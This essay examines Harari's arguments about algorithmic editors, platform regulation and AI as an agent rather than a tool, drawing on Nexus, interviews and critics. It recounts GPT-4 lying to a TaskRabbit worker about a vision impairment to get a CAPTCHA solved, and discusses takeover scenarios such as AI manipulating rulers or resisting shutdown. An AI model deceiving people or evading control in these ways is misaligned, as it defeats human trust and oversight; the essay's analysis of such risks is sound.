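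According to Summify, Harris and Harari discussed the charge that American universities are politically biased, and Harari accepted that institutions have flaws. He said people should fix them gradually and use one institution to check another, as when a newspaper exposes a corrupt court. In the 2022 conversation, according to the summary of Harris's episode, they also criticised people for doubting *The New York Times* while hardly questioning the alternatives.

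That is a fair answer to someone who has swapped a newspaper for a conspiracy website, but a weak one to someone who distrusts both. The psychology experiments support Harari, because psychologists themselves ran the new tests and published the embarrassing result. Australian Book Review describes replication as one of the ways Harari expects science to correct itself in the book. The letter is harder to reconcile with his view, because institutions check each other badly when the people in them have the same politics and the same mistake looks reasonable to all of them. Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* makes a related objection, that Harari's faith in self-correction neglects power and self-interest. He is right that destroying institutions is worse than repairing them gradually, but gradual repair needs somebody inside who wants to do it.

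### Algorithms as editors

Harari also wants to change social media. He told Harris that newspaper editors decide what the public talks about, and reminded him that Lenin and Mussolini were both editors before they ruled countries. On Facebook or X, algorithms now make most of those decisions. His main example in *Nexus* is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithm, built to keep people engaged, promoted inflammatory posts before and during the army's mass killing of the Rohingya minority in 2017.

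Experiments in the United States have found smaller effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election, and found no measurable change in how polarised the users were. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X for ten days, which changed users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment could test what happens when a whole country sees the same angry posts, or took place in a country close to mass violence.

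The first of Harari's three remedies is to make platforms liable for what their algorithms promote. He thinks platforms should be very careful about censoring a person's post, but he considers recommending it to millions of others the company's own editorial decision.

European law goes part of the way. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to act. But platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must assess how their recommendation systems could harm elections and public debate, and reduce the risk. They must also offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

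Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, platforms in the United States don't count as the publishers of what their users post. Courts disagree about whether this protection covers recommendations. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that it does. In August 2024 another, in Philadelphia, allowed a mother to sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended to her. The judges reasoned, much as Harari does, that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. But this kind of liability would do little about fake news, because the First Amendment protects most false statements that don't defame or defraud anybody, including those printed in newspapers.

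Harari's second remedy is to reserve freedom of speech for humans, excluding bots and algorithms. Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted that as a general rule. In July 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected speech, at least when the platform applies its own standards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech, and the parties settled before a higher court could decide. European law also protects companies' expression, though it allows more restrictions. The principle is also hard to apply when a bot posts a pamphlet that a person wrote, because blocking the bot would restrict that person's speech too.

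The third remedy, that bots must identify themselves, has made the most progress. *Nexus* compares fake humans to counterfeit money, which governments ban because it would destroy trust in real money. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are talking to one, unless it's obvious. The United States leaves this mainly to the states. California has banned undisclosed bots since 2019, but only where they mislead people to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026 it has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might take them for human.

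Labelling bots may not make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI, and labelling the arguments as AI-written made no significant difference to how much they changed people's minds. But Harari is also worried about fake crowds, and labels would help there, because ten thousand accounts labelled as bots can't pass for voters. The people who run such accounts won't label them willingly, so platforms would have to find the accounts first.

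## The argument that AI is an agent and not a tool

Harari told Harris that algorithms had taken over the work of newspaper editors, which implies that they make decisions. In *Nexus* he extends this idea to AI in general. In his usage, a tool does only what people decide to do with it, while an agent makes decisions and produces ideas by itself. He now considers AI an agent, but in 2018 he was still comparing it to trains.

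### What the claim means

In the prologue to *Nexus*, Harari writes that every earlier invention gave people power because they still decided how to use it. A bomb doesn't choose its target, and a gramophone can't write the symphony it plays. He told the editor of the magazine Noema that AI could come to decide which books to print and which cities to bomb, and eventually which new AIs to develop (Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*). A blog post about the book, Harari's *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new holy book. That example matters most to his theory because a machine that can write shared fictions has the ability he thinks made humans powerful.

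In The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), Harari gave the podcaster Rich Roll a test for what counts as AI. A coffee machine that makes an espresso when someone presses a button is just an automatic machine. It becomes AI if it watches a customer for weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso and makes one before she asks. If it then invents a new drink and serves her that instead, it is definitely AI.

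Chapter 6 of *Nexus* adds that computers can be members of an information network, whereas books only connect its members. A book has no effect until somebody reads it, but one computer can post a false story, a second can warn other computers to block it, and a third can interpret the commotion as a political crisis and sell shares before any person notices.

His main example is again Myanmar. People there posted cooking lessons and Buddhist sermons on compassion as well as conspiracy theories about the Rohingya. By trial and error on millions of users, Facebook's algorithm found that posts stirring up hatred and fear kept them on the site longest, so it recommended more of those posts. Harari told Roll that nobody at Facebook's headquarters spoke Burmese. (Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, so he exaggerates only slightly.) He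 accepts that hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook.

Another of the book's examples, highlighted in the Social Science Research Council's summary, involves a system with more freedom. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers asked it to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle, so it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had pointed it towards TaskRabbit and a person passed on the messages, so it did less by itself than the story suggests, but it came up with the lie without being asked to.

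Harari expects AI to gain power through bureaucracies rather than a robot rebellion. He told Gardels that the AIs of 2024 were "idiots" outside one narrow field, and compared them to a brilliant tax lawyer. On the savannah the lawyer is weaker than any lion, but inside the American legal system she is more powerful than all the lions in the world, because she knows how to use that system. He expects millions of "AI bureaucrats" to gain power in the same way, by deciding on loans, jobs, prison terms and bombing targets. He therefore doubts that a kill switch would work, since a company can shut down one faulty system but nobody can switch off all the world's hospitals, schools and armies.

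Harari's most ordinary example is a bank loan. The bank may not know why its algorithm refused a customer, and he told Roll that a full explanation could run to millions of pages of statistics. But American law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants just the main reasons, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that this applies even when the algorithm is complicated. A bank therefore can't legally use an algorithm to refuse loans if it can't identify the main reasons for each refusal.

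Harari thinks dictators should worry about AI too, even though a central computer could process all the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. It would still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has nobody to correct them. He also pointed out to Gardels that no Roman emperor lost power to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He thinks an AI adviser would find a paranoid ruler very easy to manipulate. The comparison is slightly flawed, because a Roman general wanted the throne and an AI adviser may not. But a minister who controls the adviser might want it, so the ruler should probably worry about him first.

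### What he told Harris

It's uncertain how much of this Harari said to Harris in October 2024. Harris lists "algorithms as editorial choices" and "threats to democracy" in his notes, but nothing about AI as an agent. In Summify's summary, Harari names the uncontrolled rise of AI as a danger alongside nuclear war and ecological catastrophe. He also accepts that AI could become far better than people at medicine, as long as patients know they aren't dealing with a human. He doesn't contrast tools with agents in either account. He may well have done so in the conversation, since he did in several other interviews that autumn, but the statements on record come from those interviews and the book.

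### How his view changed

The change became public in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March, Harari signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same week he published an essay in *The New York Times* with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. They argued that AI's command of language would let it manipulate the "operating system" of civilisation. In April he wrote in *The Economist* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can invent better versions of itself.

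That September, Harari asked a London audience to imagine an alien species arriving in five years. It might cure cancer, but it would take control of the world from people, and everyone would be terrified. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the real threat was "coming from California".

*Homo Deus* warned in 2016 that power might pass from people to algorithms. But Harari told Roll that AI had looked like a tiny cloud on the horizon at the time, perhaps centuries away, and that he hadn't noticed what was happening in Myanmar that year.

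The companies didn't pause, and four days before Harris released their last conversation, Harari told an audience in San Francisco that nobody had expected them to. He called the letter asking for a pause "a PR trick", according to the Center for Humane Technology's transcript. Raskin, who was on stage with him, said the letter had at least got people talking about the risks. Asking for a pause without expecting one isn't dishonest, but "trick" is an odd word from Harari, who thinks the race continues because competitors can't trust each other. He said that people who run AI companies tell him they would like to slow down but can't trust their rivals to do the same, and then tell him they expect to be able to trust the machines.

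### Who is responsible

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, objects to Harari by name. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that people who describe AI as a rival take agency away from human beings and give it to machines, or really to whoever designs and controls them. *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, from the newsletter of the software company Electe, argues more bluntly that people at social media companies met and set revenue as the goal, and that talk of an "alien intelligence" leaves nobody to blame for the outrage that followed.

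Harari invites this objection when he stresses that Facebook's managers didn't foresee what their algorithm would do. Roll interrupted him to say that the managers know now and haven't backtracked, and Harari agreed. In San Francisco, Raskin gave an example from documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed. He said Facebook could have reduced misinformation and hate speech more than its enormous spending on moderation did by removing the share button from posts that had already been shared twice. An algorithm ranked the posts, but people at Facebook decided to keep the button because removing it hurt engagement a little.

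Calling something an agent doesn't have to excuse the people responsible for it. Employers are liable for harm their employees do at work, even though employees make their own decisions. Harari wants companies to be liable for their algorithms in much the same way, and he told Roll that his point was "not to absolve the humans from responsibility".

Some companies will still try to blame their AI for its mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

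Harari fears that an AI could become a legal entity. He told Roll that an American could incorporate one, and that it could then earn money, invest it, become the richest person in the country and pay politicians to expand AI rights, all without any new law. The law is more restrictive than he says. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings, though its rules for other kinds of company are looser. The Supreme Court ruling he relies on, *Citizens United* (2010), let corporations spend money independently on political campaigning, but they still can't donate directly to candidates for federal office.

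### Intelligence without consciousness

Margaryan also argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and monitor and reflect on its actions, which machines currently can't do. Harari's answer depends on a distinction he had already drawn in *Homo Deus*. He told Roll that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and overcome obstacles, while consciousness is the ability to feel things such as pain or love. A chess program can win without feeling joy, but people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they solve problems partly through their feelings. Greater intelligence won't make a machine conscious, just as flying faster won't make an aeroplane grow feathers.

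Observers can check for forethought and self-monitoring. A program that writes a plan, tests its own work and starts again when the test fails has something that serves the function of both, whether or not it feels anything. Intention is harder to check for because philosophers disagree about what it is. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and intentions if treating it that way reliably predicts its behaviour, and on that view a good chess program already has them. Margaryan could reject Dennett's view, but that would not change the outcome for the customer who wanted a loan.

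Harari is less careful about whether machines are conscious. He told Roll that computers have "zero consciousness", and a little later that nobody knows whether an AI has feelings or only mimics them very well. The second statement is easier to defend. He is more convincing about the incentive to build AIs that fake feelings. Hitler could make all of Germany listen to his speeches on the radio, but he couldn't become each listener's close friend. An AI could, and whoever controlled it could use the friendship to sell products or win votes. Some people might also conclude that their AI friends deserve votes, and Harari imagines a country with 100 million humans and 500 million AIs.

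### One word for very different systems

A bigger problem with Harari's definition is that it covers too much. The coffee-machine test requires an AI to learn and change by itself. Facebook's algorithm, which kept adjusting to what users clicked on, passes easily. GPT-4 does worse, because OpenAI had finished training it before the public used it, and it didn't learn permanently from its conversations. Yet GPT-4 lied to get a stranger's help, which is much closer to what most people mean by an agent. Harari also told Gardels that a system isn't AI if people can anticipate everything it will do, but people can't anticipate a roulette wheel either.

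In San Francisco, Harari said that Facebook's algorithm "decided" to spread hatred in the sense that it put certain posts at the top of people's feeds. That was all it could do, and it did not know who the Rohingya were.

It makes more sense to treat agency as a matter of degree. In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested assessing it by four criteria: how loosely people specify the task, how directly the system affects the world without a person in between, how strongly it pursues a goal, and how far ahead it plans. Facebook's algorithm acted very directly but planned very little. Chan and colleagues also stressed that recognizing agency in a system doesn't relieve people of responsibility.

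AI agents in late 2026 score much higher on all four. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some can also browse the web, send email and buy things for their users. So Harari's remark about idiots is out of date, but his claim that AI is an agent is much easier to defend than it was in 2024.

### Harari's fear and Harris's

Harris fears a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals. Roll noticed that Facebook's algorithm resembles a small version of this and compared it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. In both cases, the machine does what its makers asked but causes harm they didn't want.

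Harari's version of the argument doesn't require superintelligence, so he can point to damage that has already happened. People can also recover from that kind of damage more easily. If a bank's algorithm is unfair, a court can order the bank to stop using it, and the algorithm won't resist. The superintelligent machine Harris describes might resist, and it would outmatch the people trying to stop it.

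Harris wanted something like a Manhattan Project to keep AI's goals in line with human ones. Harari said in San Francisco that clever people were trying to make AI trustworthy when they should be finding ways for humans to trust each other. He wants governments to fund an international institution that would first find out what AI companies are doing and tell everyone else. He thinks this commitment would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, because other countries can see whether a government has paid its share.

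Harari said his main fear was about "the way there" rather than the destination. Industry eventually made people richer and healthier, but along the way countries tried empires, fascism and communism because they thought an industrial society needed them. He gave humanity a C minus for that and doubted that a C minus would be enough with AI. This argument is still about what people do with a technology, so he hasn't entirely given up his earlier view.

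The two fears are compatible. Harari dismissed the robot rebellion because the AIs of 2024 were too narrow to carry one out, but that reason gets weaker as agents become able to do more kinds of work. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would also be far more dangerous if people had already given it jobs in banks and armies.

### What he said in 2026

Harari told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that AI would take over anything made of words, including law and religion, and asked whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He had presented legal personhood to Roll as mainly an American problem, but now he said every government had to decide. His own theory suggests that the takeover would be harder than he made it sound, because an AI can write a holy book, but the book has no power until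 many people believe in it.

In July he gave El País the example of an armed drone that decides which building to hit, and said an AI weapon could invent a weapon nobody had thought of. In August, Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) reported in its introduction to an interview that he thinks people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. This answers Margaryan fairly well, since people run the companies.

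In his interview with *The Economist*, also in August, the editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him about Elon Musk's forecast that within ten years AI would far surpass people, who would live in great abundance but have little control over it. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that Harari thought AI would probably be more intelligent than people by then and would take control if the race continued. But he denied that this was inevitable. In the Chinese translation by 数智奔流 (2026), *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, he says that people were still in control in 2026, and that AI's promoters reduce their own responsibility when they call the outcome inevitable.

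Harari also said that the world could cross some critical thresholds by 2028, according to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). In 2024 he had compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and expected the equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus rex in 2040 or 2050, so he now thinks there is much less time.

One of Harari's worries was that AI would run the financial system in ways too complicated for people to understand. Finance can become that complicated without AI. Before the crash of 2008, banks and regulators badly misjudged securities that people had designed. AI could make this worse, but governments could refuse to allow financial products that nobody can explain to them, as they could have before the crash.

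In October Harari talked with Carole Cadwalladr and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) took its headline from his remark that fascism isn't the worst case because "fascism is still human". He had already written in *Nexus* that a non-human intelligence might run the next totalitarian empire, so the remark is mostly a more memorable version of an old point. He also doesn't compare there how likely fascism and rule by AI are. Fascists have taken power before, and a new dictator could use AI long before AI could replace him.

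In November a Microsoft website published Harari's discussion with Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI and whose praise appears on the cover of *Nexus*. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) turns from who will be in control to whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves. Harari raised a similar question at the start of *Nexus* when he asked why people gain power so much more easily than wisdom. Suleyman argued in a 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. Avoiding it would also limit the fake intimacy that worries Harari.
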